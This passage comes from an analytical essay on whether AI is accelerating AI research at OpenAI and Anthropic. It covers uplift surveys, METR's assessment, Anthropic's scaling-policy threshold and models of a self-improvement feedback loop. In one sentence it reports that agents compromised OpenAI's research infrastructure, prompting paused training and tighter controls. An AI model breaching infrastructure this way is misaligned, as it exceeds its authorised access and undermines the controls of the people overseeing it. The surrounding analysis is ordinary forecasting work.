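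The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output than running time is. In September, OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It cautioned that its computing power had also grown significantly, so AI can't account for the whole increase. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the charts in the November report less impressive. On its reading, code per contributor has risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher have nearly levelled off.

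Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are not far behind and should have had a similar effect. That follows only if a flat number of experiments means a flat rate of progress. Researchers with much more code might choose better experiments, run larger ones or catch more mistakes beforehand. Kwa's model holds everything besides coding constant and still gives an uplift of 2.8. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, though, eight times the code could have produced very little, and the charts are consistent with both views.

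Safety restrictions might also have limited experiments. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls. In August it further restricted Astra, its most advanced model, because of evidence about the model's hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training OpenAI analysed. But researchers moved about 85 per cent of the freed capacity to other models, so the restrictions affected which experiments they ran more than how much computing power they used.

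OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these activity measures. It wrote that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, and that computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Its breakdown of agents' work is consistent with that. Use grew in every category of research work between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of agents' output. Agents did remove one obstacle outside coding itself. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

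### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

The November report also includes a survey of 101 people that comes closer to measuring uplift than any of the activity counts. OpenAI asked them what they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing power.

Suppose a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people would be as productive as the full team without agents. Having the agents is then equivalent to having 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as many staff, which is an uplift of about 1.3 under the square-root rule. The answer about computing power can be converted separately with Redwood's formula, in which losing 30 per cent of the computing power for experiments slows algorithmic progress by about 15 per cent. Labour would have to be about 1.34 times as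 fast to make up for that loss.

The two answers are surprisingly close and far below the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the constants are guesses. People may also refuse to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output, which would make the estimate too low. If respondents imagined going back to slightly older agents instead of none, their answers measure only the gain over those agents, and total uplift is higher. Still, asking people what they would give up may lead to less casual optimism than asking what percentage of their time they save.

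An uplift of 1.3 in late 2026 would put OpenAI well behind the AI 2027 scenario, which implies that labour would be about 3.2 times as fast by the end of that year. It would not put OpenAI behind forecasts that expect an abrupt acceleration later.

### How often agents finish the job

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents did best at watching training runs for problems, succeeding 79 per cent of the time between August and mid-October. They succeeded only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

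OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise in agents' success rate doesn't measure model improvement alone. If people learn which tasks agents can do and stop delegating the rest, the rate goes up even when the agents are no better. The rate understates the improvement if people start delegating harder work. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

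A success rate also doesn't measure speedup. A researcher might spend fifteen minutes explaining a task to an agent and checking the result, when the task takes three hours by hand. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do the whole task by hand.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.56 hours | 1.2 |
| 46% | 1.87 hours | 1.6 |
| 92% | 0.49 hours | 6.1 |

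The first doubling of the success rate makes this task about 1.4 times faster, and the second makes it nearly four times faster again. As with Amdahl's law, the speedup depends on the part left over, which here is the failures. A rate of 46 per cent is therefore compatible both with agents becoming far more useful within a year and with their getting stuck at 60 per cent. The example is too optimistic if checking takes an hour instead of fifteen minutes, and too pessimistic if agents often need only a small correction. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and agents probably still saved time on many of those.

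Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that AI is improving much more slowly than forecasters think. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI with the length that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times his estimate of about twelve minutes from OpenAI's data.

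Naam's argument has an advantage over most uses of uplift figures because he compares a measurement with what a forecast implied beforehand. The gap between the two is too large to dismiss as noise. But benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a researcher's request may be vague, depend on knowledge the agent lacks, or be impossible. The twelve-minute figure therefore partly reflects how people delegate. It is good evidence against assuming that an agent with a day-long benchmark score can take over a day of real work, but weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving.

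The interviews in OpenAI's November report suggest that people still matter for judgement and ideas. According to The Rundown AI's summary, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people's advantage in ideas would last. If people are losing that advantage, the bottleneck that keeps present uplift small could disappear quickly, but a handful of remembered ideas is weak evidence that they are.

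### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This measure weights tasks by the human time they take, so it is similar to the automated share in Amdahl's law.

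If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and helped with nothing else, the strict law would cap uplift at 1.35, too little to produce the doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR later estimated. If METR is right, and AI caused the doubling, much of the help must come from assisting with work that people still lead, or from doing more of the work that AI has made quick. The 26 per cent therefore probably understates the automated share that matters for uplift. It may also be too high or too low because Claude produced some of the ratings behind it.

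The rise in the share of work that Claude leads looks more dramatic than its current level. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude would lead nearly all of the work by early 2028. But the share could have risen this way so far and still level off at 60 per cent. In that case, the strict form of Amdahl's law would limit uplift to 2.5 times, however fast the models became.

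### Reading the transcripts

In February 2026 Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to see whether agents' own records could provide another way to estimate uplift, and to try to put an upper bound on productivity gains. A transcript records what someone asked for and what the agent did, so a reader can estimate how long the work would have taken by hand and compare that with how much of the person's time it took with the agent.

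The method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, and it covers real work instead of a task chosen for a trial. But it tends to give high estimates. People use agents most for the jobs agents do well, so the speedup in the transcripts is larger than the speedup across the week. If AI speeds up a fifth of someone's former workload tenfold, the transcripts show a factor of 10, while the overall uplift is only 1.22. The transcripts also include jobs that the person would never have done by hand, and someone still has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

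An upper bound on productivity gains is most useful when it is low. If the bound estimated from transcripts were 1.3-fold, a claim that the same people had become four times as productive would be very doubtful. A tenfold bound would rule out almost no claims. Transcripts also cover only work that people already give to agents, so even a precise bound would not show how soon agents will take over the rest.

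### What the companies gain from the numbers

Both companies sell the agents whose usefulness they are measuring, so they have a reason to publish large numbers and to choose measures that grow quickly. OpenAI's business essay *The work now within reach* repeats the 3.1 agent-workdays figure alongside the argument that better AI makes more work worth paying for.

Safety commitments, by contrast, give labs a reason to report less acceleration. Anthropic treats a doubling of its pace of progress as a threshold, and in its February risk report it had to argue that its model was not yet dangerous. A high measurement can lead to tighter security, delays and awkward questions from outside reviewers. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show that such consequences can be real. In the same spring, Anthropic told readers that its staff were about four times as productive and that AI was well short of doubling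 its progress. Each statement suited one of these opposing interests, but both can be true because productivity and progress are different quantities.

Secrecy probably distorts the public evidence more than exaggeration does. When METR assessed Anthropic's pace in October, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detailed data than OpenAI, whose reports he considers the standard for other labs to meet. But OpenAI also withholds proprietary information, and it acknowledges that the easiest indicators to collect, such as lines of code, may not track research progress. Labs have reason to withhold the experiments that would show most clearly whether AI is finding better algorithms, because competitors would most like to see those.

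## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

Faster work by researchers matters here only if it produces better models sooner. In autumn 2026, METR tested whether this was happening at Anthropic by measuring how quickly the company's models were improving.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place these models on the same timeline as public ones because it knew when most Anthropic staff first got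 access to them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. It includes speedup from any cause, while the progress multiplier includes only the part that comes from AI.

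METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

The redactions are a bigger problem for readers because they cover most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

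### Two slopes on a chart

The main public evidence comes from a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmark results for comparing AI models over time. Anthropic keeps its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

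That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale, because a point on the index has no natural size. Whoever builds the index has to assume how task difficulty is distributed. If a point near the top of the scale stands for 30 per cent less real improvement than a point lower down, a slope of 1.9 shrinks to 1.3. Under METR's alternative assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

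The result also depends on the chosen end point of the old trend. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview compared slopes using fewer models. Starting the new trend at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a slope 1.9 times as steep as the old one, while starting it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave a slope 4.3 times as steep. Mythos Preview scored so far above the old trend that it largely determined the slope of any short series containing it.

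One unusually good model can make a trend line steeper even if the underlying pace hasn't changed. Mythos Preview may have been such a model, with the models around it still improving at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks this explanation is still possible based on the public models alone, but that the later internal models rule it out. Adding the latest internal model raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

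A combination of a one-time jump and a lasting speedup is harder to exclude. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. If that is what happened, part of the past year's gain was a one-off, and a forecast should extend only the new slope.

### What else could have made the line steeper

Computing power, hiring, better ideas from people and training aimed at benchmarks could each raise the slope without any help from AI. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, based on the rough Redwood Research constants used earlier to convert labour speedups.

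Anthropic was already increasing its training compute each year, so the earlier trend includes that growth, and compute could steepen the trend only by growing faster. If training compute drives a third of progress, its growth rate would have to quadruple to double the overall rate of progress. A lab that had been multiplying its training compute by four each year would have to start multiplying it by 256. Such a change would be clear in internal records, and METR, which saw the records, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

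Computing power for experiments is a separate input. By the same constants, it could account for the whole doubling only if Anthropic had nearly eight times as much of it as the old trend would have supplied. A smaller excess could have accounted for part of the doubling.

One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. If Anthropic had twice as many researchers as its old growth rate would have given it, the square-root rule implies the same effect as the smaller staff working 1.41 times as fast. That would make overall progress about 1.14 times as fast. Doubling the pace through hiring alone would take 28 times as many researchers. The formula could underestimate the effect of hiring, since a recruit who knows how a rival solved a problem might save a team months, but it would have to be very wrong for hiring to explain most of the acceleration.

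*Better ideas from people* are the hardest rival explanation to dismiss, because they had sped up progress before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. At the end of that year, researchers at leading companies thought AI was making their research only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. People had nearly doubled the pace of progress, mostly by finding better ways to train models.

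AI progress may have sped up again in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview's gains and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. METR likewise judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration at first, and that AI became the main cause later.

A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which may raise its scores more than its usefulness. METR therefore also ran the analysis with models from all developers, and the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. One possible reason METR gave for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, which would make its later progress look too fast. The other is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to the true trend.

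The 1.4 can't be treated as a control group's result, because the other companies also use AI in their research. If AI had sped up every lab equally, comparing Anthropic with its rivals would show no difference. On the other hand, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, so some of its later acceleration may have been catching up.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Some interviews support a large role for AI. Brinsa quotes a researcher who said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for its attribution are redacted. The public evidence counts fairly strongly against computing power and hiring as the main cause, but it is much weaker for distinguishing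 AI's help from human ingenuity. The 80 per cent estimate therefore deserves less confidence than the claim that progress sped up.

### The part due to AI

If the pace of AI progress has doubled and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, the progress multiplier is 1.8. If the causes multiply instead of adding, the multiplier is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7.

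Both inputs are uncertain. The table uses the multiplying version and converts each result to a labour speedup with Redwood's constants. The 50 per cent rows show the effect of giving AI only half the credit.

| Pace compared with 2024–25 | AI's share of the acceleration | Progress multiplier | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50% | 1.14 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.23 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.41 | 2.4 |
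| 2 | 80% | 1.74 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.41 | 7.9 |

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In an informal Slack poll in October, answered with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. In a similar poll in March, they estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times faster.

If all of Anthropic's research labour were 12 times as fast, overall progress would be about 2.9 times as fast by Redwood's constants, near the top of METR's range. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's help by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the respondents' 12 by that factor gives 8, which would still make overall progress 2.4 times as fast. If respondents instead meant that AI was worth having 12 times as many colleagues, the labour speedup is the square root of 12, or about 3.5, and overall progress would be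 1.65 times as fast, close to the 1.7 derived from METR's figures.

Cotra interprets the polls differently. She notes that their figure of 12 closely matches her own estimate that labour must now be about 10 times as fast to double progress. But the poll fits METR's estimate under either interpretation, so the match does little to confirm either one. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

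### A threshold at two

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the risks the company watches for and how it responds to them, contains a threshold at a doubling. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions. First, Anthropic sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

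In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this judgment because its most concrete tests were saturating. A test can't measure further improvement once models get nearly everything on it right.

The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall acceleration above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

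In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The two organizations were closer to agreement than their public wording suggests. If the best estimate is 1.97, with the same measurement error as in the earlier worked example (0.25 in natural logarithms), the probability that the true figure is above 2 is about 48 per cent. Lowering the best estimate to 1.8, to allow for Anthropic's suspicion that its figure was too high, still leaves a probability of about a third. "Not yet a factor of 2" and "plausibly past the threshold" can both describe that situation, but a reader who sees only the first would probably not guess that the chance was as high as one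 in three, which is a lot for an early warning.

They may also have had different quantities in mind. In its public statement, Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, which is what the multiplier measures. The multiplier is about 1.7 on METR's later figures, still below 2. As Cotra describes the policy, its first condition concerns the overall pace, and the second requires only that AI be a plausible explanation. A doubling that is 80 per cent due to AI could therefore cross the threshold even though AI alone has not doubled progress.

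The difference in baselines favours Anthropic. METR compared recent progress with an average over about nineteen months, while the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate had been 20 per cent higher than METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.67-fold increase by the policy's.

By early November, Anthropic had said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

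### Discoveries outside the labs

If AI speeds up research as much as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, some of the effect might appear in public records of discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes of pace around January 2026 in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, because people don't always say when AI has helped.

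Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. Extrapolated from part of the year, the annual rate was about 8 times that of 2025 for cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, and 11 times for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. It was 2.8 times the 2025 rate for the Firefox browser and 2.5 times for Microsoft's products. Serious vulnerabilities generally increased less than minor ones. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 per cent for all vulnerabilities, although exploitation can come months or years after discovery.

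Mathematics probably accelerated too, but METR found it harder to say by how much. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server nearly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but this count doesn't measure the papers' value. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR considered these solutions weak evidence of acceleration because solutions to such problems had always been rare.

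Algorithms are the closest of the three areas to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration there. It examined seven long-running records, including the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware, the speed of commercial optimization software and the time needed to train a small image classifier. By August, none had shown a change comparable to those in cybersecurity or mathematics. METR called this somewhat puzzling, since researchers had reported using AI to improve several optimization records cheaply.

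METR gave several reasons some fields might accelerate more than others. People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, AI may be better suited to some problems, and the data may be worse in some fields. AI companies also have reason to keep their best algorithms secret, so a flat public record is weaker evidence against acceleration at Anthropic than it would be if the company published what it found.

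### The NanoGPT contest

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, is the public record that most resembles work at an AI lab. People have been submitting improvements for years, so it's possible to compare AI's contributions with what people achieved before. METR did this in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, an April 2026 note that classified the contributions of humans and AI agents.

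By August, METR had counted five contributions credited to AI, and they made up a fairly small share of the overall progress. Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher, joked that people had at least a few nights of good sleep ahead, since so much computing had gone into the contest with so little result.

The total improvement since 2019 is about 700-fold, or an average of 2.5 times a year. If that pace doubled in the sense METR uses for Anthropic, so that one year brought two years' gains, training time would fall by a factor of about 6.5 a year. METR couldn't tell whether the contest had accelerated. Progress nearly stopped between January and August 2025 and has been regular since September 2025. Some later entries may also have used AI without saying so.

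The contest weakens the idea that anyone with a current AI model can easily find large improvements in training, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside a lab. The contest's model has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and tricks that work at that size may not work on a model a thousand times larger. The record includes only successful ideas, so it doesn't show how many attempts AI needed for each of its five successes. Contestants may also have had less help than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic limited how useful the public version of Fable 5 is for developing frontier language models.

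### What a doubling rules out

If METR's central estimates are right, Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 was too low, and it was wrong to expect that time saved on coding would mostly be lost to waiting for review and computing power before it benefited the finished model. AI clearly did not slow Anthropic's researchers in late 2026 as METR found it had slowed experienced programmers in early 2025.

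The acceleration also surprised Lifland and colleagues, the forecasters who had expected the most. They had updated their model less than three months earlier, and even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI by November. They now put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Using Redwood's weight of two thirds for algorithms reduces the lead to a month or two, because an overall multiplier of 1.7 then corresponds to about 2 for software alone. The scenario reaches that level around the end of 2026.

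A result that was unlikely under both views is still evidence for the one under which it was more likely. In the earlier worked example, where the fast forecast already had a median of 1.6, a reading of 1.7 raises an undecided person's belief in the fast view only to 55 per cent. If the result had a 4 per cent chance under the fast view and a 1 per cent chance under the slow view, the same person's belief would rise to 80 per cent. Few people who expect slow progress published a probability for 2026, so nobody knows which calculation is closer to the truth. Either way, the result is strong evidence that automation is ahead of the AI Futures Project's August schedule.

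It is still reasonable to call the acceleration modest when describing the pace of progress, but misleading when describing how much work AI is doing. The acceleration is about as large as the one that people achieved in 2024 with reasoning models, and far below the 25-fold and 250-fold multipliers for software in AI 2027's later stages. However, it is several times the gain that Greenblatt expected, and it probably required research labour to become about four times as fast.

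How much work remains is still unclear, because automating very different shares of the work can produce the same labour speedup. METR's comparison also can't show whether the pace is still rising. Suppose one lab's pace doubled in October 2025 and then stayed constant, while another's rose steadily from 1 to 3 times the old rate over the following year. Both would have made two years' worth of progress by October 2026, but the second would be moving 50% faster than the first and still accelerating. Halfway through the year, their scores would have differed by only about four points on Anthropic's index. For comparison, dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what appear to be versions of the same model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted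 the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

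## The argument that the present feedback loop is too weak

A doubled pace at one lab could be the start of runaway acceleration, or it could fade as the easier improvements run out. The outcome depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates from current data that this self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

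Naam's argument is better than the inference from small uplift because he compares how much AI helps now, which is all an uplift figure measures, with what the next round of improvement requires. He still expects very fast progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

### What loop strength means

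Naam credits his chart of the loop to a model from the Elasticity Institute, a group of economists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model. Two of the paper's nine authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR.

Suppose a lab doubles its algorithmic efficiency, so it needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. If it uses the saved computing power to train a better model, past trends suggest the model will score about 4.5 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. The better model adds to the lab's research effort, which combines the work of people and AI with the computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently added about 9 per cent to research effort, so 4.5 points would raise it by almost half.

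Diminishing returns enter at the last step, when the lab uses the extra effort to look for further improvements. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, but only while research effort also roughly tripled. At that rate of return, a lab that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the effort to double it again in the same time. The better AI model gives the lab only 1.48 times the effort. In the simplest model of this feedback loop, the next doubling would take about 35 per cent longer, and later doublings would take longer still, unless the lab added people or chips.

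Multiplying the three links gives the strength of the loop:

loop strength = 6.5 × 0.087 × 1 ≈ 0.56

The 6.5 is the number of index points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The 0.087 is the gain in research effort per point, before rounding to 9 per cent. The 1 is the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

If the product of the three links is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with no growth in staff or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. With the other two links fixed, this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15 per cent for each point a model gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

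### How large is the shortfall?

The 9 per cent comes from a rough calculation. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview over those 16 points. On these figures, the loop would have to be a little under twice as strong, which is a much smaller shortfall than Naam's.

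They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. The figure also describes how much faster people work, while research effort also includes computing power. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold labour speedup multiplies research effort by only 2.1.

The strength the loop needs also depends on how fast algorithms improved in the past. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency tripled each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If the same growth in effort produced more progress, the return to research was higher. The table shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be to sustain itself under each assumption. A value below 1 means that it is already self-sustaining.

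| Gain since early 2025 | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort up 4 times | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Researchers 4 times as fast, effort up 2.1 times | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Researchers twice as fast, effort up 1.5 times | 6.5 | 3.1 |

The 0.8 deserves little weight because it depends on taking the staff's estimate at face value and assuming that research effort only tripled each year while efficiency grew tenfold. But informed people have proposed all the inputs that produce the eightfold spread in the table. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, found suggestive but highly uncertain evidence of increasing returns to AI software research and argued that claims about an explosion rest on weak data.

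Spending can also be used to estimate the strength of the loop. If a lab spends its money well, the share it spends on running AI for research indicates how much its research depends on AI. Older estimates imply that one index point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If AI accounts for a tenth of research spending, a point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. That matches Naam's range, but labs don't publish the spending share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it started at 1 per cent or less.

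Both methods describe the recent past, and the loop could be getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues think it is. Polls of Anthropic's staff don't clearly show this. Between March and October 2026, staff estimates of their own speedup rose from 4 times to 12 times, while the company's models were gaining about 29 points a year on its version of the index. The estimated speedup therefore grew by about 6.5 per cent for each point gained, which is no higher than the earlier average. However, the polls were casual, and a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch AI's.

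Even a loop below 1 speeds up progress. If staff and chips keep growing steadily, a loop of 0.5 eventually doubles the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, because each improvement leads to another half as large, then a quarter as large, and so on. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that the loop has passed 1. But it fits poorly with Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2, which would eventually add only 11 to 25 per cent to the growth rate. A loop in that range could add more for a while, until researchers had used up the easier ideas. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold, points out that a loop can pass the threshold before any acceleration becomes visible.

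### More agents, more friction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects the feedback loop to lose efficiency as it grows. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is becoming central to building new models but predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential.

Part of the loss comes from coordination. A researcher gains a great deal by going from one agent to three or four. Some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and Lambert expects AI models to have the same problem when they manage agents. Copies of one model also tend to come up with the same ideas. He argues that the gains level off as a lab adds agents, until progress is limited by the intuition of its best few researchers and the time experiments take.

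Lambert also thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. A lower error also doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training (the later training that makes a raw model useful) is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

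Naam found a gap in task length between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI, which supports this point. The gap was 33-fold when he compared the same models and 41-fold with Google's data.

Friction counts against later acceleration only if it gets worse, because the present strength of the loop already reflects the present amount of friction. Under the square-root rule, for example, every tenfold increase in agents multiplies speed by 3.2. That is wasteful, but the ratio stays the same however many agents there are. For Lambert's argument to hold, the gain must shrink with each tenfold increase, perhaps from 3.2-fold to 1.5-fold and then to 1.1-fold. His example makes this plausible when a person hands out the tasks. It is less convincing for AI that can choose its own experiments, and he gives little direct evidence that such AI would reach the same ceiling. He does have a precedent in AutoML,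 the automated search for better model designs, which many people expected to transform research when he was a doctoral student but which never changed his job.

### The same loop at 50 and 99 per cent automation

Even an exact measurement of the loop's strength would apply only to the present mix of human and AI work. Under the spending method, with the higher estimate of what an index point is worth, the loop's strength is about 0.2 when AI accounts for a tenth of research spending, almost 1 when it accounts for half, and almost 2 when it accounts for all of it. With the lower estimate, the strength reaches just under 1 even when AI accounts for all spending.

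Amdahl's law leads to a similar result. The researcher's coding, originally half of the job, now goes ten times faster and takes only two of the remaining twenty-two hours. Making the AI another 10 per cent faster would therefore speed up the whole job by only 0.8 per cent. If AI did 99 per cent of the job at tenfold speed, the same 10 per cent improvement would speed up the whole job by 9 per cent. That is about eleven times as much acceleration, more than enough to close the gap Naam describes.

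The next table shows the resulting loop strengths for two invented systems with a fixed supply of chips. Both start at 0.15, so they would need to become 6.7 times stronger to reach 1, which is well within Naam's range. They differ in the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and computing power. Both use the weights from Redwood's formula for these two inputs and keep the return to research constant.

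| Automated share | AI's speed on that share | Loop strength if labour can partly replace computing power (σ = 1) | Loop strength if it mostly cannot (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 10 times | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 10 times | 1.50 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 100 times | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 100 times | 1.65 | 0.05 |

At σ = 1 and tenfold speed, the strength of the feedback loop passes 1 when about 94 per cent of the work is automated. Someone who measured it at 50, 70 and 90 per cent would correctly find it too weak each time, but would be wrong to conclude that it would stay too weak. Forethought's argument that feedback could overcome diminishing returns is also about a lab where AI has already automated the research.

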